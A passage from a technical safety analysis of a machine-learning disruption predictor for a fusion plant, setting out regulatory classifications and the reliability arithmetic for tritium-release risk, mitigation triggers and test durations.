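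|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result of a miss | A badly planned discharge | Damage to the machine | A release of tritium |
| Region in the 2024 regulators' paper | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Usage level in ISO/IEC TR 5469 | D, or C if it affects safety margins | C, or D if isolated | A1 |
| US fusion licence | Probably no review | Probably no review | Part of the dose calculation |
| EU AI Act, if the plant were in the EU | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk | High-risk |

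The first column applies only if staff keep the same operating margins when they use the model's advice. If they come to trust the predictor and run closer to the limits, disruptions might rise from 40 to 80 a year. The mitigation system would then have to work twice as often, even though the model never sent a command. This is the same problem as in the turbine example, so staff should track the disruption rate after they introduce the model.

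Once the predictor is connected to the injectors, a false alarm can trigger an unnecessary injection. Before the plant can use the second column, engineers have to show that such an injection cannot hurt anyone, for instance because interlocks keep people out of the hall and the vessel can take the load. They also have to show that the vessel would survive a missed disruption. Suppose the tolerable rate for a tritium release is once in 10,000 years. With 40 disruptions a year and no credit for mitigation, the vessel may fail in at most one out of 400,000 disruptions.

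Suppose the designers choose a lighter vessel that would fail in one unmitigated disruption out of 1,000. Without mitigation, the plant would have a release about once in 25 years. It would meet the tolerable rate if the predictor and injectors together failed in no more than one disruption out of 400, or once in ten years. That is one failure in 20,000 operating hours, which is too frequent to qualify even as SIL 1. Showing with 95% confidence that the plant meets this limit would still take 1,197 disruptions in a row without a failure, or about 30 years.

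The designers could add a second, simpler trigger. If it independently caught 90% of the disruptions that the first system missed, the first system could fail in as many as one disruption in 40, and a test would need 119 disruptions, or about three years. A threshold on the locked-mode signal, the obvious choice, would probably not be independent, because learned models tend to miss late-locking modes and the threshold probably would too. The second trigger would need a different measurement, such as radiation from the core, and the designers would have to test both triggers on the same disruptions to find out how often they fail together.
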